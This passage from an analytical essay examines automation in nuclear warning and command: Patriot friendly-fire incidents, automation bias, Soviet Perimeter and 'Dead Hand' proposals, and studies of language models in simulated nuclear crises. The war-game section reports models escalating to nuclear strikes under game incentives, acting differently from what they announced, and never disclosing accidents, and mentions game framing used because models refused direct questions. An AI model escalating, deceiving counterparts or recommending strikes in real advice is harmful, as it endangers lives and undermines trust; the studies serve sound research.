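Commanders then put launchers on standby so that they could check again before anything fired. According to Hawley, this safeguard failed when interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military's investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement, like agreement between warning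 sensors, is weak evidence if the same fault misled all three.

In the first case, a person decided to fire, but he relied on a classification he had little means of checking. In the second, an officer gave an order without realising that it would launch a missile.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, criticised the procedures themselves, calling Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and recommending more control by operators. The Army's own board of inquiry, as Hawley reports it, criticised training that emphasised rote drills over critical thinking, and a "blind faith in technology". According to an Army briefing reported in Government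 Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of focusing on ballistic missiles had made officers less skilled at tracking everything else in the air.

American Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or about one in every 20,000, and by that measure Patriot was extremely accurate. But they fired at only nine Iraqi missiles, so friendly aircraft made up two of their eleven targets, or 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. Patriot stopped every missile that threatened a defended area, or all but one if the least certain interception failed.

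Afterwards the Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system fires. The Army also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that crews made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Six minutes and "attack, 97 per cent"

Suppose a leader has six minutes to respond, and a machine displays "attack, 97%". He needs to know whether 97% is the chance of a real attack given everything known. If the program uses the uncorrected base rate described earlier, in which attacks are as common as quiet days, the figure means only that the signals are about 32 times as likely in an attack as on a quiet day (97 ÷ 3). The table gives the real chance of attack in that case.

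| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance after "97%" |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3% |
| 1 in 10 | about 78% |
| 1 in 2 | 97% |

A leader who approves a launch without knowing which row of the table describes his situation has not really judged the evidence. He would also need answers to several other questions, some of which cannot be settled in six minutes.

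| What he must check | Does it fit in six minutes? |
|---|---|
| What the percentage means | Only if an adviser learned this beforehand |
| Whether sensors of different kinds agree, with the same software processing neither | Yes, if officers have direct feeds and started checking before he joined |
| Whether anyone is running a test or repairing a fault | Probably, with a phone call to the right person |
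| Whether the launch could be an exercise, a scientific rocket or a limited strike | Partly; tracking takes time and a notice may have gone astray |
| What the software discarded, and whether another explanation fits | Hardly, unless a separate team is already working on it |
| Whether his forces could retaliate after an attack | Only if planners have settled this in advance |
| Whether a strike option is lawful and what it would do | Only for options that lawyers and planners have already reviewed |

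A leader could not spend all six minutes asking questions. If joining the conference and hearing the warning took one minute, explaining the options took two and giving the order took one (these figures are invented), two minutes would remain. In November 1979, even officers with direct sensor feeds needed up to six minutes to dismiss NORAD's false alarm. A leader today would therefore depend on people who had begun checking before he joined the call. Petrov could make few of these checks in 1983.

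Whether the leader can refuse also matters. If he trusts his submarines to survive, he can leave the 97 per cent unresolved and wait. If he believes he must launch now or lose his weapons, asking for his approval adds little, and the ICRC's warning that a human can become a "rubber stamp" would apply to him.

### The case for machine advice

People also make serious mistakes without machines, and a good tool may catch some of them. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who had done badly during practice benefited from AI advice if they knew something about AI. When they changed their answers, those with the least background in AI were right about 50 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. A tool could also set out options that tired staff had overlooked, including waiting.

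Automation bias need not cancel out these benefits. If a machine errs in 10 per cent of cases and its users catch half of the errors, 5 per cent of cases still end in a mistake. A better machine that errs in 1 per cent of cases would lead to a fifth as many mistakes, even if its users caught none of them. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators, and warns that crews who trust a system too little can also fail.

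Machines can save a great deal of time. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for finding targets, in which twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. But a team of twenty has fewer people who might notice that something is wrong, and commanders may not spend the saved time on checking. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces reportedly used Maven to make decisions in minutes that had taken hours or days, and this helped them attack thousands of targets in a short period.

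The cadets' results suggest that training could help, but it may be hardest to give to the person who decides. A Patriot operator can practise on hundreds of simulated tracks and learn where the system fails, whereas a president has many other duties and may join a nuclear conference for the first time in a real emergency.

### From air defence to nuclear decisions

Participants in the experiments made quick choices alone, with nothing at stake. A nuclear decision would involve advisers and have enormous consequences. Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, so a leader might be less inclined than a survey respondent to follow a machine. But the advice in the experiments was apparently right only about half the time, and participants had not seen it succeed over a long period. A real warning program would probably be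 far more accurate, which might make its users less vigilant. However, duty officers who have dismissed hundreds of harmless detections might learn to distrust it.

Patriot is closer to the nuclear case in some respects. Trained crews made lethal decisions in about a minute, believed that waiting might kill them, and faced a threat far rarer than the harmless objects around it. But their missiles were defensive, and a wrong shot killed one or two people. A president would have more advisers and, in many scenarios, several more minutes. Hawley believes that specialists can predict what kinds of errors people will make with automation, but not when or how often. The Patriot cases are therefore good reason to expect that a leader or his staff might accept a false machine assessment under pressure, but we can't estimate from them how likely that is.

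## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The harm automation bias could do depends on what the machine recommends. Researchers have tested what large language models recommend by putting them in simulated crises and recording which actions they select. Models reached the level of nuclear use in nearly every game in one experiment, but selected nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers in another. Much of the difference comes from the rules of each test.

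### How the experiments work

Many of these experiments are war games in which a language model plays a national leader or advises one. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a game that other researchers have since reused. One language model plays eight invented countries, each with its own history and aims, which react to one another over fourteen simulated days. Each day, a program sends the model a prompt for each country that sets out the rules and the state of the world. The model responds by writing the names of actions from a list of 27, which ranges from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. A language model then summarises the consequences, and the summary goes into the next day's prompts.

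Each action has a score, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack, so thirty peaceful steps would offset one nuclear attack. The researchers ran every simulation ten times because a model's answers vary. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At a low temperature, the model nearly always writes the most probable next word. At a higher temperature, it picks less probable words more often.

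Rivera and colleagues tested five models in games that began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly during a game. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers retrain a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

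### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 warheads and better technology, while Beta has 347 warheads and a much larger army. The prompts describe Alpha's leader as cautious and anxious about his image, and Beta's as cunning and unpredictable. One of seven scenarios determines what is at stake, such as a test of an alliance or a race for rare minerals.

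Each turn, a model first assesses the situation and its opponent, then forecasts the opponent's next action. It then announces an action and separately chooses what it actually does, which may differ from what it announced. Both sides move at the same time. They choose from a ladder of thirty actions, described to them only in words. Payne gave each action a number for his own analysis.

| Number | Action |
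|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of concession, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | All forces return to where they were before the crisis |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 725 | Carry out several tactical strikes and threaten strategic ones |
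| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory, and the wider the gap between the two actions, the more it gains. A lead of five points wins the game outright. Actions at nuclear levels carry a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which moves the action one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident learns that the escalation was accidental.

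Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of 21. The next table gives each model's results as a share of the 14 sides it played, counting each game against itself as two sides.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or above (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
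| Strategic threat or above (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear attack (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The second row overstates actual use because it counts every action from 450 upwards, including the threats at 850 and 950. If Beta has already fired a tactical weapon and Claude, playing Alpha, only threatens Beta's cities, Claude is counted as a user of nuclear weapons. The effect on the total for all games is probably smaller. Payne mentions only three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so at least 17 of the 21 games, or about 80 per cent, seem to have involved real use.

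The counts also include accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear attack (1000) in two games because accidents raised its selections of 950 and 725 to that level. Only Gemini chose an all-out attack deliberately, in one game.

No model made a concession. In roughly 650 decisions, none chose any of the eight options below zero, even when losing badly. The mildest action chosen was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

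### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its highest level in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Sides on which it reached 450 or above | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
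| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one. It escalated about as far in both conditions. Gemini's results changed little.

In the contest for minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote in its reasoning that "there is no future turn to recover" and that it would certainly lose without using nuclear weapons. It chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

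Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect on this change from the scenario's, because the games with deadlines also used more alarming scenarios. In one, the opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and success required "decisive nuclear action". Another involved a plot to overthrow the government and included the statement that "all options must be considered". The games without deadlines used only the milder scenarios about alliances and rising powers. Payne also reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when the prompt stated that survival depended on striking first. This suggests that the deadline itself had an effect, although those rounds don't appear among the nine open-ended games in his tables.

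An alarming prompt did not determine the outcome either. Gemini launched its only deliberate all-out attack on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. Claude opened the same scenario by returning its forces to their starting positions, because the prompt rated confidence in the intelligence as only moderate.

A deadline in these games also differs from one a president would face. It ended the game but didn't reduce the time the models had to think. A country that used a nuclear weapon on the last turn kept its territory and faced no consequences afterwards, so the usual reason for restraint was absent.

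### How the models reasoned about bluffing

Each model could act differently from what it announced, so Payne measured how often its actions were close to its announcements. The figure was 75 per cent for GPT-5.2, 72 per cent for Claude and 50 per cent for Gemini.

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of the escalation ladder, but went further than announced 70 per cent of the time in the middle and 60 per cent of the time near the top. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when the stakes were low and exploiting it when they rose. That may be right, but sorting the turns by how extreme the action was would produce some of this pattern anyway, because most of the other actions a model could have announced are lower on the ladder than an action near the top.

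The models also wrote a good deal about whether the other side was bluffing. In one game, Claude called GPT-5.2 a habitual bluffer because it kept doing less than it threatened. In another, GPT-5.2 made a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out a conventional assault. On the next turn, Gemini wrote that a "clear-eyed reading says Alpha [GPT-5.2] is bluffing" and forecast another conventional attack. GPT-5.2 then chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an all-out attack.

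Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. However, the model had announced tactical strikes on that turn and chose them. According to his more detailed description of the rules, Gemini could not see the announcement until the turn was over. So Gemini was badly wrong about its opponent, but there is little evidence that GPT-5.2 had planned to deceive it.

Some of the talk of bluffing also reflects the roles the models were given. Gemini called its unpredictable reputation "a tool, not just a trait" in a game where it played Beta, whose leader the prompt describes as unpredictable. Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its own style on either side. The program feeds each step's text into the next, so a model's written reasoning can influence its choice, but Payne cautions that nobody can be sure the reasons it writes down produced its action.

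The other side de-escalated on its next turn after only 27 per cent of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling the opponent about them, but no model ever did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

### Results that point the other way

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. The researchers, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, put each multiple-choice question to eight models five times. Experts in international relations wrote the scenarios, 76 of which concerned escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. No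 model chose nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models on a single decision and found nearly the opposite. The model advises a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. The prompt says that the leadership expects to win, and a launch always wins. The prompt does not mention casualties. Five of the nine models launched in most runs, whether their country was losing, level or far ahead.

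GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear power | Reached 450 or above on 1 of 6 sides |
| Payne, deadline | 12 to 20 turns against a nuclear power | Reached 450 or above on all 8 sides |
| Touchent, English prompts | One decision, with no possible retaliation | Launched in all 90 runs |
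| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question at a time | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The 95 per cent rate in Payne's tournament is per game, while the benchmark's rate is per question. A game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a question offers only one, so a low rate per decision can still produce a high rate per game. In the tournament, models took an action at 450 or above in 28 turns before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had also done so in the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 650 decisions, or 11 per cent. The lower limit is about 4 per cent. Both limits are higher than the benchmark's rate, but much closer to it than 95 per cent is.

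### Prompts and rewards

The designs of these games explain much of the escalation in them. In Payne's game, a player gains territory by escalating further than the opponent and loses it by conceding. Nuclear exchanges wear down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't affect the score. This makes it less surprising that no model ever conceded. In Touchent's game, nuclear use carries no penalty, and one of GPT-5.2's explanations describes it as having "no modeled cost" (translated). A model that launches under these rules is responding to them correctly, so the launch is weak evidence of what the model would advise if the prompt described the dead.

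But the rules don't fully explain how the models behave. In Touchent's English game, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its country was level or ahead, although launching would have guaranteed victory. Models respond differently to the same incentives, which would be useful for buyers to know before they choose one.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. When its country was far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding one sentence that told the model to do all its reasoning in English, and did not mention nuclear weapons, raised the launch rate with the English prompt from 40 to 93 per cent. When the model was told to reason in Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 per cent. Touchent suggests as an explanation that Japanese text about nuclear weapons focuses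 more on their victims.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used the same sensitivity to reduce escalation. They repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to escalate readily. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut its average escalation score, initially 6.37, by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. Adding a summary of research on escalation to the prompt cut it by only 8 per cent. The countries still escalated over the fourteen days, but more slowly.

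Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that earlier results were not a fixed property of the technology, but it covered one model in one scenario, with ten runs for each setting, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. It also suggests that a hurried or aggressive user could push a model toward escalation.

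### Stakes and human players

Nothing was at stake in these simulations, but that matters less for models than for human players, who might be bold in a game and cautious when their own families could die. A model advising a real headquarters would have nothing to lose either. A bigger concern is that a model may answer differently when a prompt looks like a game. There is some evidence that it does, since Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

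A bigger limitation is that Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues did not compare the models with people. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his games remarkably high by historical standards, but no leader has ever had to decide under the rules he set. He also concedes that eighty years without nuclear war may be partly luck.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models simulated teams of such players. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but how aggressive they were depended on the model used and on whether it wrote out a discussion between the players or only stated their decision.

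This game had no nuclear options. ChinaTalk's introduction to its interview on nuclear weapons and AI describes AI systems in war games as "more trigger-happy than humans", but this comparison supports only the narrower claim that models sometimes escalated more than experts in a conventional crisis. These studies did not test whether models would use nuclear weapons more readily than people in the same game.

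No state is known to propose letting a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes this. His results therefore can't be used to estimate the probability that AI will start a nuclear war. They are more relevant to the work before a decision, when staff draft options, predict the other side's moves and rehearse crises.

### What this means for advice and staff planning

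Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer at the US command in Europe who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. The officer would probably ask only once. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which put each escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

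If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks it once has a 20 per cent chance of receiving that recommendation, with no sign that the model usually advises something else. If he asks five times, he has a 67 per cent chance of seeing the threat at least once, but he can also see that it is a minority answer. Lowering the temperature would make the answers more uniform and hide the model's uncertainty without improving the advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the benchmark on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

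The models' answers also varied with the country they advised. Averaged across the eight models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 per cent of the answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real doctrine, since a quarter of the answers for China that the researchers reviewed in detail mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, covering crises more generally, in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. Neither result shows planners whether a model playing an adversary makes realistic choices.

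A model's behaviour on one task does not reliably predict its behaviour on another. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model in the benchmark, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control in 69 per cent of its answers. Its developer or a defence ministry would have to test it separately for each use.

Staff often have to predict what an opponent will do, and Payne's tournament gives some idea of how well models do this. Claude's forecasts were close to the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. In several of the serious errors, an opponent that had been restrained for many turns suddenly escalated. A leader would most need a good forecast at such moments, but forecasts based on past behaviour are least reliable then, whether a model or a human analyst makes them.

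Language models could let a staff rehearse a crisis hundreds of times, which would be far too expensive with people. But the rehearsals might be less varied than they seem. Lamparth and colleagues found that simulated players did not reflect differences in background and personal preferences, and that their discussions contained little real exchange. Even a hundred such games could therefore lack an officer whose dissent changes the outcome.

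Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem normal. This is plausible, because officials may come to see an option as ordinary if the tools keep suggesting it. But none of these experiments tested whether a model's advice changes the minds of human decision-makers in a nuclear crisis.

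## Sending and carrying out orders, and automatic retaliation

Once a leader has decided to fire, other machines must carry the order to the crews and reject any order the leader did not give. Few people object to software that routes messages or finds faults. They object mainly to machines that could send the order themselves. The Soviet Union built a system that came close to this, and two American analysts want the United States to have a similar one.

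### From the order to the launch

The president's code and the codes in the crews' safes authenticate orders. They prove who sent an order, but not that he had good reason to. If a false alarm had misled the president, his order would still pass every check.

The order must also reach its recipients, so the military has several links for sending it. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) distinguish between a "thick line", the full range of communications available before an attack, and a "thin line", the much poorer service that should survive nuclear blasts, electromagnetic pulses and cyberattacks.

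Extra communication links, like extra warning sensors, help most if they fail independently. Suppose an attack has a 20 per cent chance of destroying each of three links (these numbers are invented). If the links fail independently, all three would fail in 0.8 per cent of attacks. But if all three needed the same relay software, and that software failed in 5 per cent of attacks, the order would fail to arrive in 5.8 per cent of attacks, about seven times as often.

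Two people must act together to carry out a launch order. Avin and Amadae point out that an attacker would therefore have to win over two insiders instead of one. Many weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that block the weapon until someone enters a code.

The Soviet Union added a broader barrier. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that in peacetime its launch systems physically could not carry out an order until the leadership issued a "preliminary command", which switched on the links. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but nobody could have tested whether the system met that goal.

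Codes and locks mainly restrain the lower ranks. Blair wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that the Russian and American militaries each held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack, although it was widely believed that they had to get them from their presidents.

### Routing, fault detection and cyber defence

Lowther and McGiffin note that the superpowers began to automate message traffic in the 1960s. Software can reroute messages when a link fails, detect equipment that is about to break down and look for intruders on the network.

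People often call these the lower-risk uses because the software neither judges whether an attack is under way nor chooses a response. Engineers can also test it properly, because communications networks carry traffic and suffer faults every day, which provides far more real examples to learn from than nuclear attacks do. Most mistakes would only delay a message or send a technician to check a working machine.

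A cyberattack could make an automated system fail badly. Security engineers try to reduce a system's "attack surface", meaning all the points at which an attacker can interact with it, by removing functions and cutting network connections. Avin and Amadae observe that autonomous software tends to enlarge the attack surface because it needs many functions and many sources of data. Attackers could also use automation to bombard a program with inputs until one exposes a weakness, or use machine learning to search procurement records for the equipment a rival has installed. A patient state might try to become a supplier of the components. These scenarios are hypothetical, and Avin and Amadae concede that it is hard to trace a path from a hacked peripheral system to an unauthorised launch.

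A network can also produce false messages without an attacker, as happened in June 1980 because of a faulty chip. An older account, FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, describes similar trouble in Russia. The central command system periodically entered a "loss of regime" mode in which it could not send commands, and a few missile silos or regiments reported being in "combat mode". The main system could still prevent an accidental launch, and Russian officials denied that their controls were weakening.

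Redundant communication links make forgery a greater concern, because a false order, like a real one, needs only one working link to reach a crew. Crews must therefore be able to verify the message itself, whichever route it took.

Satellites and logistics networks often serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and their owners may protect them less carefully because they do not think of them as nuclear. In a conventional war, an enemy might attack such a satellite without knowing its nuclear role, and the victim might conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces has begun.

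A cyber-defence program might detect an intruder and disconnect a command post. Officers who lose the line can try another. But if a retaliation system treats silence from the leadership as a sign that the leaders are dead, it will count the effect of a routine security measure as part of the evidence for a launch.

### How Perimeter works

Perimeter, often called Dead Hand in the West, is the Soviet system for retaliating after an attack has killed the leadership or cut it off. Podvig gives the most careful account of how it fits into the chain of command:

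1. The early-warning system reports a possible attack. A duty officer at the General Staff, the military high command, connects the leaders over a secure network. The call probably has to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
2. If the leaders agree, they use their "nuclear suitcases" to send the preliminary command. This switches on the links for a launch order and authorises a reserve command post to act if certain conditions are met.
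3. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally from nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Leaders who are still alive can then order a launch or decide against one.
4. If nobody is left to decide, the reserve post must confirm the explosions and establish that it has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
5. The reserve post sends the launch order by command missiles. They fly over the country and radio the order directly to individual silos, bypassing everyone in between.

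The preliminary command is not a launch order, so Podvig thinks leaders might issue it fairly readily. A false alarm from the satellites could therefore reach the second step, but it should stop there because no warheads would explode.

The main dispute is over what the officers at the reserve post do between the fourth and fifth steps. Podvig says nobody outside knows how much freedom they have. Soviet documents from the 1980s mention an automatic mode, which the leadership would have switched on in a "threatening period" while warning the enemy that it had done so. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and according to the same documents the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

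Blair relied on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. In his account, the General Staff activates a radio station by sending it part of the unlock codes. A small team there carries out some mechanical procedures, but everything else is automatic. Devices register the loss of contact and the nuclear explosions, put together a launch order and transmit it to command rockets up to 600 miles away. The rockets, and the nuclear missiles that receive their signal, launch without any action by local crews.

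Russian sources translated in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* also contradict one another. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, wrote that Perimeter made decisions independently and left combat duty in June 1995. Viktor Yesin, chief of staff of the missile forces from 1994 to 1996, later said that Perimeter was working and that Russia had improved it.

| Account | Who or what decides once the leaders are gone | Later status |
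|---|---|---|
| Podvig | Someone in the chain of command; automatic mode never used | Basic procedures probably unchanged |
| Blair | Equipment, with a small team for mechanical tasks | On alert in 1993 |
| Timoshenko | The system itself | Withdrawn in 1995 |
| Yesin | Does not say | Working and improved |

Yesin is the better witness on whether Perimeter survived, since he held a senior post in the missile forces when it was supposedly withdrawn. Podvig's account of who decides whether to launch seems more reliable than the others. It draws on Soviet documents, and the abandoned plan for an automatic mode may explain why some insiders described the system as automatic. But there is little public evidence, and Russia may have changed the system since.

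Blair also describes a test on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. The missile took off and relayed the order to a much larger missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to the Kamchatka peninsula. This showed that the relay worked, but it does little to settle the dispute. The General Staff had started the exercise, so the test was not evidence that a machine could tell when the leadership was dead.

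RAND, an American research institute, lists a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war. If Podvig is right, this could happen only if leaders had issued the preliminary command, the sensors registered explosions, and the reserve post lost contact with Moscow, all together. But these conditions might not be independent. During a crisis, a single accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could both trigger the sensors and cut the post's communications.

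### The case for automatic retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin start by noting that the time for a decision is shrinking. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have needed hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut this to minutes, and new weapons may cut it further. An engineer they quote says that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at at least five times the speed of sound, could hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles are slower, but they fly low and take winding routes to avoid radar.

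An enemy could fire such weapons first at the command system, to kill the president or cut him off before he could respond, an attack known as decapitation. If the enemy expected this to succeed, the threat of retaliation might no longer deter it, however many American missiles survived. A machine that could carry out the president's stored instructions without him would remove the reason for such an attack.

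In Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 proposal, the president decides in advance how to respond to different attacks. AI then detects an attack, picks the matching response and directs the forces to carry it out. They stress that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. That also makes it more dangerous, since Perimeter responds only after nuclear explosions, whereas their system could respond to missiles still in flight or to a false alarm.

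Lowther and McGiffin considered three other options. The United States could build forces that would survive any first strike, but it might still lose many citizens and its leaders. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, an option they call "antithetical to American values". Or it could place missiles close to its enemies, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI might ease the problem only "to a small degree". They mainly wanted the government to address the problem, by whatever means.

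The six-minute figure applies only at short range, because a missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers a little over 500 kilometres in that time. A missile launched from the sea could reach Washington that quickly, but not silos far inland, and submarines on patrol are hard to find. The new weapons therefore give a stronger reason to protect the chain of command than to fire before the warheads land.

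### What its supporters clarified, and the debate in 2026

Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin answered some of their critics in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They oppose using a general AI and want many narrow programs, each with a single job such as analysing infrared data. Several programs of different design would do each job. If the programs' results differed, a person would have to step in.

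They also distinguish between two modes. Shortly after taking office, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind him of his choice during the emergency conference, but he would still give the order. In automatic mode, the system would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response he had chosen. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy that he had done so.

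Much of this would be useful without the automatic mode. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises. Working through scenarios in peacetime would give them some practice and require no new software.

The automatic mode is harder to defend because the software determines whether an attack is happening and which scenario it resembles. Lowther and McGiffin say that this mode gives AI no decision-making authority, because the president has already chosen the responses, but he has only decided what to do if a certain attack happens. The rule for disagreements is also a problem if an attack has killed the people who could step in. The system would then either do nothing, which makes retaliation uncertain, or fire even though its own programs give conflicting results. Soviet leaders considered a very similar arrangement, including the warning to the enemy,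 and did not adopt it.

Deterrence also requires the enemy to believe in the system. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, surveyed over 100 British MPs and over 1,000 members of the public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that a computer would launch the weapons automatically if it detected an intervention, while others read that humans controlled them.

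Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. It made members of parliament 9 points more likely to support backing down, though on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. With about fifty members in each of the two groups, 9 points is about five people, so chance could explain much of that result. The survey also told people that the system existed, whereas a real state would be reluctant to share its code and would have reason to bluff.

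The experiment is only indirect evidence for Lowther and McGiffin's idea, because it tested a threat made to protect an invasion. It also shows a drawback of the idea, which is that if automatic retaliation makes threats more convincing, an aggressor can use it too. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose building such systems, partly because they could be hacked or malfunction.

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, takes a more ambivalent position in *Salvific User Error*, published in the journal Survival in 2026. According to a summary by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, he argues that doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, and that AI should not decide to launch. But he also thinks that nobody can guarantee compliance with a ban, so an attacker may suspect that retaliation would be automatic, without human hesitation, and be less likely to strike. Orlando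 compares this to the "madman theory", in which a leader gains leverage by seeming irrational. If he is right, a state can get some of the deterrent effect from suspicion alone, without building the system, but would lose it by convincingly promising never to build one.

In the introduction to its interview with the two former officials, ChinaTalk says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Podvig's history offers some support for this. The Soviet Union had no radars far outside its borders, so even with satellites its leaders had little time to respond to a warning. They planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, which would be impossible if the order could not get through. The plan could work even if few weapons survived. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but these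 could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Russia therefore has a strong reason to want command missiles that can deliver an order after an attack, but a weaker reason to let a machine give that order.

### A test with numbers

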